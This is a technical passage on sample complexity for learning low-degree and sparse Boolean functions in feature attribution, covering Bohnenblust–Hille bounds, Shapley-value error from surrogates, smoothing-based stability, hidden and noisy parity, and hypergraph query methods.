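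$$\Bigl(\sum_S |F(S)|^p\Bigr)^{1/p} \le B_d \max_x |f(x)|, \qquad p = \frac{2d}{d+1},$$

where the constant $B_d$ depends on the degree but not on the number of features. For d = 1, the exponent p is 1 and the inequality is easy to prove. Choose the mask that makes the terms for all single features agree in sign with the constant term. At that mask, |f| equals the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, so this sum is at most 1. If 1,000 features have coefficients of equal size, each is therefore at most 0.001, and together they contribute at most 0.001 to the variance. A bounded function of degree 1 can't hide much variance in many tiny coefficients.

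For higher degrees p lies between 1 and 2, and that is enough. Suppose every estimate is within b of its true value. There are then two sources of error:

- Every kept coefficient has true size at least a − b, so by the inequality there are at most $B_d^p/(a-b)^p$ of them. Each contributes a squared error of at most $b^2$.
- Every discarded coefficient has true size below a + b, so its square is at most $(a+b)^{2-p}|F(S)|^p$. Together, the discarded squares add up to at most $(a+b)^{2-p}B_d^p$.

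Neither bound contains n. The number of features enters only through the logarithm in $N = (2/b^2)\ln(2D/\delta)$. With $a = b(1+\sqrt{d+1})$, the total error is at most ε once

$$N \ge \frac{e^8 d^2}{\varepsilon^{d+1}}\,B_d^{2d}\,\ln\frac{n}{\delta} .$$

This grows much more slowly with n but faster as ε shrinks. The table compares the two methods for 1,000 features and δ = 0.01, using the error bounds before the last simplification. It assumes that f takes only the values −1 and 1, because Arunachalam, Dutt, Gutiérrez and Palazuelos found the exact constant, $2^{(d-1)/d}$, for that case.

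| Degree | Mean squared error ε | Keep every coefficient | Keep only large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 184 million | 3.5 million |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1.8 billion | 3.5 billion |
| 3 | 0.1 | 81 billion | 240 million |
| 3 | 0.01 | 810 billion | 2.4 trillion |

These numbers of masks are sufficient, but fewer may be enough. At ε = 0.1, the threshold reduces the number by a factor of about 50 at degree 2 and about 340 at degree 3. At ε = 0.01 it gives no reduction, so the theorem of Eskenazis and Ivanisvili takes the smaller of the two bounds. The threshold helps more as the number of features grows. Going from a thousand features to a million multiplies the number of masks needed at degree 2 by 1.75 million for the first method and by 1.75 for the second.

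The saving is also only in model runs. The algorithm still computes an estimate for every one of the D sets, and at degree 3 that means 167 million averages over 240 million masks. (Finding even a single large coefficient without checking every set is a notoriously hard problem when the outputs are noisy.)

The number of masks must grow with n. Suppose f indicates whether one unknown feature is present. Two given features agree in all N masks with probability $2^{-N}$, and when they do, the masks can't distinguish which one f depends on. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili use this to prove that more than $\log_2 n$ masks are needed if the method may fail with probability at most 1/(2n). For 1,000 features that is only 10 masks, but the bound grows with n at the same rate as the upper bound. With Streck, they later proved a matching lower bound, which *Subspace Uncertainty and Sharp Sampling Thresholds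 on the Boolean Cube* (2026) cites alongside the upper bound.

### How fast the constant grows

Bohnenblust and Hille proved their inequality in 1931 for complex polynomials, to answer a question about the convergence of Dirichlet series. Blei proved the version for on/off features in 2001. The size of $B_d$ matters for learning because the sample bound raises it to the power 2d. Until 2026 the best bound, due to Defant, Mastyło and Pérez, was $\exp(\kappa\sqrt{d\log d})$ for some constant κ.

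In August 2026 Pellegrino and Teixeira proved that the constant for complex polynomials grows only polynomially. Within weeks, *Polynomial Growth of Bohnenblust-Hille Constants on the Hamming Cube* (Ivanisvili, 2026) extended this to on/off features, with the bound $B_d \le Kd^{27}$. The AI tool Grok Bots generated the proof when prompted with Pellegrino and Teixeira's paper, and Ivanisvili checked it and wrote it up.

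The argument splits the features at random into two groups. A term with twelve or more features usually has at least a sixth of them in each group. Fixing the features in one group leaves a function of the others whose degree and maximum are no larger than those of f, so the same unknown bound M applies. Combining the bounds for the two groups shows that the terms with twelve or more features contribute at most ¾M to a weighted version of the sum. Terms with fewer features contribute at most $Kd^{22}$ by a classical inequality for polynomials. Therefore $M \le Kd^{22} + \tfrac34 M$, which gives $M \le 4Kd^{22}$. Removing the weights adds a factor of $d^5$.

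Ivanisvili did not try to optimize the exponent. Slote, Tseng and Volberg had an exponent of 9 in an earlier draft of *An $m^{2.943}$ Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (2026). They reduced it to 2.943 by improving the estimates for terms of up to three features and choosing the weights more carefully, and they think 2.943 is unlikely to be optimal. *Polynomial Bohnenblust–Hille bounds for product of cyclic groups* (2026) gives a similar result for features with K values, such as the four letters of DNA.

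To see the effect on learning, insert $B_d \le Cd^{2.943}$ into the sample bound:

$$B_d^{2d} \le C^{2d}\,d^{\,5.886\,d} = \exp\bigl(5.886\,d\ln d + 2d\ln C\bigr).$$

The exponent in the earlier bound was $2\kappa\,d^{3/2}\sqrt{\log d}$. The new exponent grows more slowly, like $d \log d$, so the guarantee needs far fewer samples at high degrees. For degrees 2 and 3 the result changes little, because nobody has worked out $C$, and $d^{5.886d}$ is already about 270 million at $d = 3$. Even if $B_d$ were 1, the smallest conceivable value, the factor $1/\varepsilon^{d+1}$ would remain. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor alone multiplies the number of samples by ten for each additional degree.

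### Average and worst-case accuracy

All of these guarantees concern error averaged over masks. A surrogate can be accurate on average but badly wrong at the particular masks its users often care about, such as the one that gives the highest output.

van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Tight $L_{\infty}$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, give an extreme example. Code each feature as −1 or 1 and let f be the average of all n. With n = 1,000, the surrogate −2.16f has a mean squared error of only 0.01, yet the mask that maximizes it is the one that minimizes f. (The variance of f is only 0.001, so $R^2$ would expose this surrogate immediately, at −9. Reporting an absolute error without the variance is risky.)

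They therefore ask how many queries it takes to bring the error below ε at every mask. For fixed d and ε, and for s no larger than n, the answers grow as follows:

| Assumption about f | Exact outputs | Noisy outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Degree at most d | $n^d$ | $n^{d+1}$ |
| At most s parity terms | about $sn$ | $ns^2$ |

Without noise, a deterministic method for the low-degree case needs exactly D queries, and a randomized one needs at least D/2. For 1,000 features and degree 2, even a randomized method needs at least 250,000 queries, whereas the number needed for a small average error grows only logarithmically with n. The lower bounds hold even if each query can depend on earlier answers.

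A rough calculation shows where the extra factors come from. Suppose each output has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A least-squares fit of D coefficients to N well-chosen queries has an error variance of about $\sigma^2 D/N$ at any one mask. There are $2^n$ masks, and the largest of their errors is about $\sqrt n$ times the typical one, so N has to be about $\sigma^2 nD/\varepsilon^2$. In the sparse case, the s relevant sets could be any of the $2^n$ subsets, so there are $2^n$ coefficients to estimate, and the largest errors among them are about $\sigma\sqrt{n/N}$. Up to s of these errors can add up at a single mask, so $N \approx \sigma^2 ns^2/\varepsilon^2$. Van Doornmalen and colleagues reach this rate with random masks by keeping the s largest estimated coefficients, but this again requires searching all $2^n$ sets. Their low-degree bound uses chosen masks.

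Most models return the same output for the same input, but the values of f are still noisy when each one is an estimate, for instance an average over a few randomly chosen background rows.

### How the error reaches Shapley values

If the surrogate is within ε of f at every mask, each of its Shapley values is within 2ε of the true one, because a Shapley value is an average of differences between two outputs.

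For average accuracy the conversion is less favourable. Let R(S) be the coefficients of the error f − h. Since Shapley values are linear, the error in the value of feature i is

$$\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(h) = -2\sum_{\substack{S \ni i \\ |S|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{R(S)}{|S|} .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of such a sum is at most the root of the sum of the squared weights times the root of the sum of the squared coefficients. By Parseval's identity, the second factor is at most the root-mean-square error of the surrogate. Therefore

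$$|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(h)| \le 2\Bigl(\sum_{\substack{S \ni i,\ |S| \le d \\ |S|\ \text{odd}}} \frac{1}{|S|^2}\Bigr)^{1/2} \times \text{root-mean-square error}.$$

*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* has the corresponding inequality for removed features drawn from their own distributions, where the weights are different.

At degrees 1 and 2, the only odd-sized set that contains i is {i}, so the factor is 2. At degree 3 with 1,000 features, 498,501 sets of three also contain i, each with weight 1/9 in the sum, and the factor becomes $2\sqrt{1 + 498{,}501/9}$, or about 470. Each Banzhaf value depends on a single coefficient, so its factor is 2 at any degree.

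The bound of 470 is attainable, for all practical purposes, by a function that satisfies all our assumptions. Let A be the average of $\chi_j\chi_k$ over all pairs of features other than feature 1, and let

$$f = \tfrac12\chi_2 + \tfrac12\chi_1 A .$$

This function has degree 3 and lies between −1 and 1. The surrogate $h = \tfrac12\chi_2$ has an $R^2$ of 0.999998, but it gives feature 1 a Shapley value of 0 instead of the true value, −1/3.

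The reason is that random masks and Shapley values weight set sizes differently. A random mask of 1,000 features keeps 500 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. The pair parities in A nearly cancel when about half the features are present, but nearly all equal 1 when almost all or almost none are. The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight, so about 90% of its weight falls on sets with fewer than 450 or more than 550 features, sizes that random masks almost never produce.

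Small errors of this kind are harmful only if there are many of them and they have the same sign. If the error involves at most 100 sets of three that contain feature i, the factor is at most 7. Errors with independent random signs mostly cancel. The main risk is discarding many small coefficients of the same sign, as the thresholding algorithm may do. If Shapley values are the goal and f has degree at most 3, keeping all the estimates is safer. Each Shapley value is then an unbiased average over the sampled masks with a standard error of at most $470/\sqrt N$, so 22 million masks reduce it to 0.1.

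The errors in the Shapley values add up to the surrogate's error at the full mask minus its error at the empty mask, so their sum can always be checked with two model runs. In the example, the surrogate changes by −1 between the two masks and f changes by −2, so the surrogate's Shapley values account for only half of the total.

### Majority, a function that is only roughly low-degree

Real value functions rarely have an exact low degree. One function that doesn't is the majority vote f over 1,001 features, which is 1 if most of them are present and −1 otherwise. The number of features is odd so that there are no ties.

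Each single feature has a coefficient of size 0.0252, which is the probability that the other 1,000 features split evenly. The squares of these 1,001 coefficients add up to 0.637, so the single-feature terms account for about 64% of the variance. This share approaches 2/π as the number of features grows. Coefficients of even-sized sets are zero. The 167 million sets of three account for another 11%, although each has a coefficient of only about 0.000025 in size. The rest is spread over larger sets, and reaching 95% would take terms of up to roughly 100 features.

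Estimating every coefficient still gives unbiased estimates, but the surrogate's mean squared error is the sampling error plus the variance above degree d. Thresholding is less reliable because the Bohnenblust–Hille inequality, which requires a bounded function of low degree, does not apply. The single-feature part of majority is not bounded by 1, since it reaches 1,001 × 0.0252, or about 25, at the full mask. A threshold of 0.03 would discard every coefficient, including the single-feature terms that hold 64% of the variance.

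The Shapley values of the low-degree surrogates are much worse than their $R^2$ suggests:

| Surrogate | $R^2$ | Shapley value of each feature | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact terms up to degree 1 | 0.64 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Exact terms up to degree 3 | 0.74 | −8.4 | 0.050 |
| Majority itself | 1 | 0.002 | 0.050 |

All coefficients in the table are exact, so more samples would not help. The degree-3 surrogate approximates majority better on typical masks, but at the full mask it is about −4,200 instead of 1, and this error carries over to the Shapley values. The Banzhaf value is correct in every row. I think this is a strong argument against computing Shapley values from a surrogate fitted only to uniformly random masks, unless someone has separately checked its accuracy on very small and very large masks.

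### Smoothing by random masks

One can also average a function until it is close to low-degree. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, study random masking. To evaluate the smoothed function at a mask, keep each of its present features with probability λ, independently, and average f over the results. An AND term on a set T survives only if all its features do, so

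$$a(T) \text{ becomes } \lambda^{|T|}\,a(T).$$

With λ = 1/2, a pair term shrinks to a quarter and an AND of ten features to about a thousandth. For the three-word function used earlier, $-3x_1 - 3x_2 + 2x_3 + 8x_1x_2 + 3x_1x_2x_3$, the smoothed version is

$$-1.5x_1 - 1.5x_2 + x_3 + 2x_1x_2 + 0.375x_1x_2x_3 .$$

Smoothing lowers the score of the full phrase from 7 to 0.375 and changes the Shapley value of "never" from 2 to −0.375. It removes the interaction that made "never fails" positive, so an explanation of the smoothed model can't replace an explanation of the original.

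Random masking shrinks parity terms less neatly, because it moves part of their weight to smaller sets. Random flipping switches each feature to its opposite state with probability (1 − ρ)/2, which multiplies F(S) by $\rho^{|S|}$ without moving weight between sets. With ρ = 1/2, the terms above degree 3 keep at most $(1/2)^8$, or 0.4%, of their original variance. After this flipping, 99% of the majority function's variance is at degree 1.

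### Stability guarantees

Jin and colleagues use smoothing to study a different property of explanations. Many methods report a set of selected features, and ideally, showing the model a few more features would not change its prediction. In one of their images, a vision model recognizes a loggerhead sea turtle from the selected patches, but adding three more patches changes the prediction to "coral reef".

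An earlier method, MuS, smooths the model to guarantee that adding up to r features doesn't change the prediction. A change to one feature matters only if the random mask keeps that feature, which happens with probability λ, so it changes each smoothed class probability by at most λ. The prediction therefore stays the same as long as r is at most the gap between the two highest class probabilities divided by 2λ. Since the gap is at most 1, the guarantee covers at most two added features when λ = 0.25. A smaller λ can extend the guarantee to more features but reduces accuracy further.

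Jin and colleagues replace this with the stability rate, the probability that the prediction stays the same when up to r further features are added at random. It is a single probability, so sampling estimates it well regardless of the number of features or the degree of f. Estimating it to within ε with probability 1 − δ takes $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ samples, or 150 for ε = δ = 0.1. They also certify what they call hard stability if every sampled addition preserves the prediction, and this test needs only 22 samples at the same settings. That certificate is weaker than the one from MuS, because up to 10% of the possible additions may still change the prediction.

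The sampling test doesn't require smoothing, but the AND expansion offers an explanation of why smoothing can make a model more stable. Let γ be how far the output can move before the prediction changes. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a larger move is at most the average size of the move divided by γ. That average is at most a weighted sum Q of the absolute AND coefficients of the terms that the added features can switch on. Each of these terms has at least one feature, so smoothing multiplies its coefficient by λ or less, and the lower bound on the stability rate rises from 1 − Q/γ to 1 − λQ/γ.

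The published formula for Q omits terms that combine a selected feature with an added one. In the three-word example, adding "fails" to "never" changes the score by −3 + 8 = 5, but the formula includes only the −3. The omitted terms can simply be included in Q, because smoothing also shrinks them by at least a factor of λ. A more serious limitation is that the theorem keeps γ fixed, even though smoothing also moves scores toward the decision boundary. If f has only single-feature terms and the boundary is at 0, smoothing multiplies every score by λ. No prediction changes, so the stability rate stays the same even though the bound improves.

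Whether smoothing helps therefore has to be tested. Jin and colleagues tested three vision models on images divided into 196 patches and the language model RoBERTa on tweets. They used the top 25% of features as the explanation. On images, LIME and SHAP gave the most stable explanations, and all methods did better than random selection. On tweets, the methods were hard to tell apart. In a separate test with randomly selected features, mild smoothing (λ of at least 0.5) generally raised the stability rate, most clearly for the two ResNet vision models. RoBERTa and the vision transformer lost accuracy more gradually as smoothing increased, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the random masking used to train these models.

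## Hidden parity: a short function that samples fail to reveal

The algorithms of the previous section estimate a coefficient for every set of up to d features, even when only one set has a non-zero coefficient. To see whether an algorithm could find that set more directly, we can take $f = \chi_S$, the parity of k unknown features out of n. As before, f is +1 when an even number of these features are kept and −1 when an odd number are kept.

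This function has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, yet no smaller set of features has any average effect, because the remaining hidden features are equally likely to make the count even or odd.

### Scores of zero for features that matter

With k = 2, this is XOR in another coding, so every Shapley and Banzhaf value is again zero. The two hidden features get the same scores as the n − 2 irrelevant features, although flipping either hidden feature always changes the output by 2. Pair scores do reveal them, since the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices both give the pair a score of 4.

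With k = 3, the output falls from +1 at the empty mask to −1 at the full one. The hidden features share this change equally, so each has a Shapley value of −2/3. Their Banzhaf values are still zero. The Shapley values now identify the right features, but their small negative values don't show that each feature lowers the output by 2 in half of its contexts and raises it by 2 in the other half. An additive surrogate with the Shapley values as slopes has an $R^2$ of −1/3. Pair scores don't help this time, because every pair has Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices of zero.

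How hard it is to find the hidden set depends on which masks one has and how reliable the outputs are. The table is for ten hidden features among 1,000:

| Masks and outputs | Masks needed | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random, exact outputs | 1,010 | Linear algebra |
| Uniformly random, 10% of outputs flipped | 263 determine the set | No feasible method known |
| Each feature kept with probability 0.9, 10% of outputs flipped | About 16,000 | One average per feature |
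| Uniformly random, greedy decision tree | No realistic number | The first split gains nothing |

### Exact outputs

Let $w_i$ be 1 if feature i is hidden in the parity and 0 otherwise, and let b be 0 for an output of +1 and 1 for −1. Every mask then gives a linear equation,

$$w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n = b \pmod 2.$$

In an example with three features, the mask that keeps features 1 and 2 gives +1, so $w_1 + w_2 = 0$ modulo 2. Keeping 2 and 3 gives −1, so $w_2 + w_3 = 1$, and keeping only 1 gives −1, so $w_1 = 1$. The solution is w = (1, 1, 0), the parity of features 1 and 2.

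Gaussian elimination works modulo 2 just as it does with ordinary numbers. A wrong set satisfies each random equation with probability 1/2. With 1,010 masks, the chance that any wrong set among the $2^{1000}$ possible sets satisfies all the equations is therefore below $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand.

If k is known to be 10, there are only $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ candidates, and 85 masks are enough to identify the right one with 99% probability. Gaussian elimination doesn't help here, because 85 equations in 1,000 unknowns have a vast number of solutions and the sparse one is hard to find among them. It is a well-known open problem whether any polynomial-time algorithm can learn sparse parities from so few samples (ten Cate, 2026, *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas*).

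### Noisy outputs

If noise flips each output with probability 10%, the task becomes learning parity with noise. A batch of 1,010 equations is then error-free with probability about $10^{-46}$, and a few wrong equations are enough to ruin the solution.

*Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* points out that a number of samples proportional to n is enough to determine the parity, even with noise at any constant rate below 1/2. For ten features among 1,000, a union bound shows that 263 masks are enough for 99% confidence. But finding the set means comparing all the candidate sets, and no known shortcut makes this feasible.

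The best general algorithm is due to Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003). It relies on the fact that adding equations cancels features but accumulates noise. At a flip rate of η, the sum of t equations has correlation $(1-2\eta)^t$ with the truth. At 10% noise that is 0.64 for two equations and 0.028 for sixteen, but about $10^{-48}$ for the five hundred or so that Gaussian elimination might combine. So the algorithm looks for sums of very few equations. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, describe the steps:

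1. Divide the features into blocks, and sort the masks into buckets according to which features of the last block they keep.
2. In each bucket, pick one mask and add its equation to all the others. The last block cancels.
3. Repeat with the next block until only the first is left. Each round doubles the number of original equations in a sum.
4. Look for a sum in which only feature 1 remains. Its right-hand side is a vote on whether feature 1 is hidden.
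5. Collect many such votes from fresh batches of masks and take the majority. Do the same for every other feature.

With 100 features in five blocks of 20, each vote combines at most 16 equations and is right with probability of about 51.4%. About 23,000 votes are enough, each from a batch of about nine million masks. The total is about 200 billion masks, far fewer than the $10^{30}$ possible sets. For 1,000 features, the method would need more than $10^{50}$ masks. In general, the time and the number of samples grow like $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, only slightly slower than exponentially. Lyubashevsky's 2005 variant needs only $n^{1+\gamma}$ samples, for any small constant γ, but takes time $2^{O(n/\log\log n)}$.

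Gaussian elimination works when the noise is very low. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong, 36% of the batches contain no errors, and a few rounds of elimination succeed. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) identifies easy cases of a related problem in which each mask keeps only k features. Even for that problem, a wide range of noise rates and sample sizes remains unresolved.

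Gaussian elimination needs f to be exactly a parity, so it can fail even when the model always gives the same output for the same mask. If the model follows the parity on 90% of masks and other features decide the rest, the equations contradict one another much as they do with noise. The worst case is harder still. Ten Cate shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a parity that fits noticeably more than half of a given sample, even when some parity fits nearly all of it.

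### Why averages don't help

Many methods use samples only to compute averages. Kearns's statistical-query model describes such methods. The learner chooses a function q of the mask and the output, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of q over all masks, accurate to within a tolerance τ.

For a parity, this average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[q(x, f(x))] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{q(x,1)+q(x,-1)}{2}\right] + \mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\chi_S(x)], \qquad g(x) = \frac{q(x,1)-q(x,-1)}{2}.$$

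The first part is the same for every S, and the second is the Fourier coefficient of g at S. By Parseval's identity, at most $1/\tau^2$ sets can have a coefficient larger than τ in magnitude. For all other sets, the first part alone is an accurate enough answer, so each query rules out at most $1/\tau^2$ candidates. With τ = 0.001 and ten hidden features among 1,000, the learner needs at least $2.6 \times 10^{17}$ queries.

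This bound is proved without assuming that any problem is computationally hard. It covers the coefficient estimates of the previous section and, roughly, regression and gradient descent on large random batches, which mostly use averages. It does not cover Gaussian elimination or the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm, because both combine individual samples. The Blum–Kalai–Wasserman algorithm runs in polynomial time when the parity involves only the first $O(\log n \log\log n)$ features, so it can learn a class that statistical queries cannot.

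Memory imposes a second unconditional limit. Gaussian elimination on 1,000 features stores about a million bits. Raz proved in 2016 that any algorithm whose memory grows more slowly than n², where n is the number of features, needs exponentially many samples. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (2026) describes this as the first result of its kind.

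### Noisy parity after October 2026

Cryptographers assume that learning parity with noise is hard for all algorithms, but no one has proved it. In autumn 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a similar assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each, takes exponential time.

That refutation doesn't carry over. Noisy parity is an assumption about random instances, and whether one can derive it from any worst-case assumption is a central open question, according to Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*. The new algorithms are also too slow to be a threat where samples are plentiful. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

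$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

where n is the number of variables. This grows faster than the Blum–Kalai–Wasserman bound. Even if somebody could write noisy parity as a 3-SAT formula with one variable per feature, the older algorithm would win, and the obvious encodings need far more variables than that.

The November results on lattices come closer, since learning with errors, the lattice problem behind much of post-quantum cryptography, is the analogue of noisy parity with larger numbers. But the algorithm described in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) needs a quantum computer and solves the structured versions of that problem, RingLWE and ModuleLWE, so it isn't an attack on noisy parity.

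Kothari and his co-authors wrote in late September that the two algorithms from 2003 and 2005 were still the best known, and neither of these later results improves on them. Cryptographers also continue to rely on related assumptions. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026), from November, bases public-key encryption partly on a sparse version. The assumption therefore still stands, but the evidence for it is mostly that attempts to refute it have failed, and such failures are weaker evidence than they were a year ago.

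### Choosing the masks

A hidden parity is hard to find only when the learner can't choose the masks. Someone explaining a model usually can choose them, which makes the parity easy to find.

When outputs are exact, binary search can find the hidden features. It starts with two masks that give different outputs, switches half of the features on which they differ in the first mask, and runs the model again. The new output differs from one of the two old ones, so the search keeps the two masks whose outputs differ and repeats. With 1,000 features, after about ten runs the masks differ in a single feature, which must belong to the parity. The search then holds that feature fixed and starts again. Finding ten hidden features takes roughly 120 runs, plus a few more to check that none are left.

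When the noise is random, we can test whether feature i is in the hidden parity by running the model on a mask, then again with feature i flipped. Without noise, the two outputs would differ exactly when the feature is in the parity. With 10% noise, this comparison is right 82% of the time. We then decide each feature by a majority vote over 57 such pairs, which takes 114,000 runs for 1,000 features.

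This breaks down if the errors follow a pattern. Suppose the model disagrees with the parity on a fixed 40% of the masks. The two runs in a pair can then mislead up to 80% of the time, if the wrong masks are badly placed. Goldreich and Levin found a way around this in 1989, for a problem in cryptography:

1. Draw t random masks and guess the parity's true value at each. There are $2^t$ possible guesses, and one of them is right.
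2. Combine the masks in every possible way, keeping a feature if an odd number of the chosen masks keep it. This gives $2^t - 1$ new masks. The guess fixes the parity's value at each of them, because the parity of a combination is the product of the parities.
3. Flip feature i in each new mask and run the model. If the output differs from the fixed value, count a vote that feature i is hidden.
4. Take the majority for each feature, and test the resulting set on fresh masks. Repeat for every guess, reusing the same model runs.

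If the guess is right, each vote depends on only one run and is correct 60% of the time. The new masks are pairwise independent, which is enough to make the majority vote reliable. For 1,000 features, t = 18 gives a success probability above 90%, but the 262,143 votes per feature require 262 million runs in total.

Kushilevitz and Mansour turned the idea into a search for all the large coefficients of any bounded function. They decide on one feature at a time. Let A be a subset of the first j features, and let W(A) be the sum of $F(S)^2$ over all sets S that contain exactly A among those j features. Then

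$$W(A) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(y,z)\,f(y',z)\,\chi_A(y)\,\chi_A(y')\bigr],$$

where y and y′ are independent random choices for the first j features and z is a random choice for the rest, the same in both runs. To see why, hold z fixed. Averaging $f(y,z)\chi_A(y)$ over y leaves only the terms whose sets match A, and squaring and averaging over z turns them into a sum of squared coefficients.

The search starts with the empty set. At each step it splits every surviving set A into two cases, with and without the next feature, estimates both weights and drops the negligible ones. For the parity of features 1 and 3 out of three features, the surviving set is {1} after the first step, {1} after the second and {1, 3} after the third. By Parseval's identity, the weights at each step add up to at most 1 for a function between −1 and 1, so there are never many surviving sets. Random samples can't replace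 the chosen pairs of masks, because two random masks almost never agree on hundreds of features.

The number of runs is polynomial but can still be large. Finding coefficients of size 0.1 takes nearly five million pairs of runs for each weight estimate. Sparse transforms such as q-SFT, described earlier, need far fewer runs when a few terms account for nearly all of the function.

Instead of designing individual masks, one can keep each feature at random with probability 0.9 rather than 0.5. With ten hidden features, the average output is then $0.8^9 = 0.134$ when a given hidden feature is present and −0.134 when it's absent, while the presence of an irrelevant feature doesn't change the average. About 10,000 such masks are enough to distinguish hidden from irrelevant features across all 1,000 features with roughly 95% probability, or 16,000 at 10% noise. The hardness of noisy parity therefore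 applies to people who use uniformly random masks, either by choice or because they have no alternative, for example when they only have a log of earlier runs.

### Greedy learners and staircases

A decision tree picks whichever split reduces the squared error most. On uniformly random masks, splitting on feature i reduces it by the square of that feature's own coefficient, $F(\{i\})^2$. For a hidden parity of two or more features this is zero for every i, so the first split is a matter of chance. If the parity has two features, a path with ten random splits includes one of them about 2% of the time. With three, the tree has to hit two of them by luck before the third shows any gain. (Masks that keep 90% of the features would help here too: the first split on one of three hidden features then removes 20% of the variance.)

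Adding lower-order terms gives $f = \chi_1 + \chi_{12} + \chi_{123}$, which has variance 3. Splitting on feature 1 reduces the variance by 1. Inside each branch $\chi_1$ is constant, so $\chi_{12}$ equals $\pm\chi_2$, and feature 2 now has a positive gain. After the split on feature 2, feature 3 does too. A tree with eight leaves therefore reproduces $f$ exactly, even though the three-way term contributed nothing to the gain of any first split.

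Abbe, Boix-Adserà and co-authors named this structure the staircase property in 2021. They proved that a layer-by-layer training method for neural networks learns such functions in polynomial time. They later broadened the property to include $\chi_1 + \chi_2 + \chi_{123}$, where the first two terms together contain all but one of the third term's variables.

In 2023 Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz introduced leap complexity to measure how far a function departs from this ideal. When the function's non-zero terms are listed in some order, each term brings in some number of new features. The leap complexity is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes it smallest. It's 1 for both examples above, 2 for $\chi_1 + \chi_{23}$, and k for a lone parity of k features. They conjectured that stochastic gradient descent takes about $n^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$ time, and proved a version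 of this for two-layer networks on Gaussian inputs under extra technical conditions. With 1,000 features, going from a leap of 2 to a leap of 3 would multiply the time by about a thousand.

The lower-degree terms also have to be large enough to detect. If the coefficient of $\chi_1$ were 0.01, splitting on feature 1 would reduce the error by only 0.0001, and distinguishing that gain from chance would take tens of thousands of masks. Whether a greedy method works on a real model therefore depends on the model. A later section covers the evidence that interactions in language models are hierarchical.

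### The smallest possible number of masks

An output of ±1 carries at most one bit, so T runs can distinguish at most $2^T$ sets, however the masks are chosen. Identifying ten features out of 1,000 takes $\log_2(2.6 \times 10^{23}) = 77.8$ bits, which means at least 78 runs. If 10% of the outputs are flipped, each run provides at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about 147 runs. The 85 and 263 random masks that determine the parity are not far above these limits, so uniformly random masks are nearly as informative as possible, although they are hard to decode.

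Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, derived limits of this kind for common explanation methods in April 2026. They treat the explanation as a message and each model run as one use of a noisy channel. If k of n features matter and a run provides at most C bits, the number of runs T must satisfy

$$T > \frac{k}{C}\log_2\frac{n}{k}.$$

For a linear function with Gaussian noise, C is $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + \text{signal variance}/\text{noise variance})$. If the signal variance is 100 times the noise variance, C is 3.33 bits, and finding ten features among 1,000 takes at least 20 runs. That minimum is based on an underestimate of the number of possible feature sets, and the exact count raises it to 24.

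They also state the limit for adaptive masks, where each choice can depend on earlier outputs. The proof for this case has a gap because it computes the information per run from what is known at the outset, and what is known changes as outputs come in. For outputs of ±1, the counting argument above avoids this problem.

In their test with 12 features, two of which mattered, an exhaustive search began to succeed at close to the predicted number of runs. Sparse regression, as in LIME, needed more runs, and ordinary least squares needed the most. In another test, they explained an image with 300 masks and divided it into ever smaller patches. The explanation was accurate when there were far fewer patches than masks, but failed as the two numbers became similar. A finer heat map therefore needs more model runs.

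These experiments rest on the assumptions that a linear surrogate is the right kind of explanation and that interactions are interference. When Karakaya and Ercetin removed all the noise but added strong pairwise interactions, linear methods still made errors, and a stronger signal did not remove them. A hidden parity is the extreme case, because with uniformly random masks a linear fit would never find its ten features, however many runs it used.

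## Hypergraphs: recovering AND terms from chosen queries

A hidden parity is easy to find with chosen masks partly because it is a single term in the parity basis. Other functions have few terms in the AND basis instead, and computer scientists usually treat recovering them as a hypergraph problem.

A hypergraph is a graph whose edges can join any number of vertices, and each edge may have a weight. Bshouty and Mazzawi (2010), in *Optimal Query Complexity for Reconstructing Hypergraphs*, study additive queries, in which we choose a set of vertices and learn the total weight of the edges that lie entirely inside it. This is the AND expansion, with vertices as features, each edge S as an AND term with coefficient a(S), and the chosen set as a mask. In a digital circuit, for example, the vertices can be logic gates and each edge can be a wire together with all the gates it connects. A query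 then counts the wires whose gates all belong to the chosen set.

The parity basis is a poor fit for such functions because the number of parity terms in an AND doubles with each added feature. One hypergraph discussed below has an edge with 331 vertices, which would take about $4 \times 10^{99}$ parity terms. The number of AND terms in a parity also roughly doubles with each added feature, so the methods in this section are no use for finding parities of many features.

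### Splitting the terms into bins

*Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (Erginbas, Kang and colleagues, February 2026) presents two algorithms that find the AND terms by group testing. Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 to screen soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood samples from many soldiers and tests the mixture, and a negative result clears them all.

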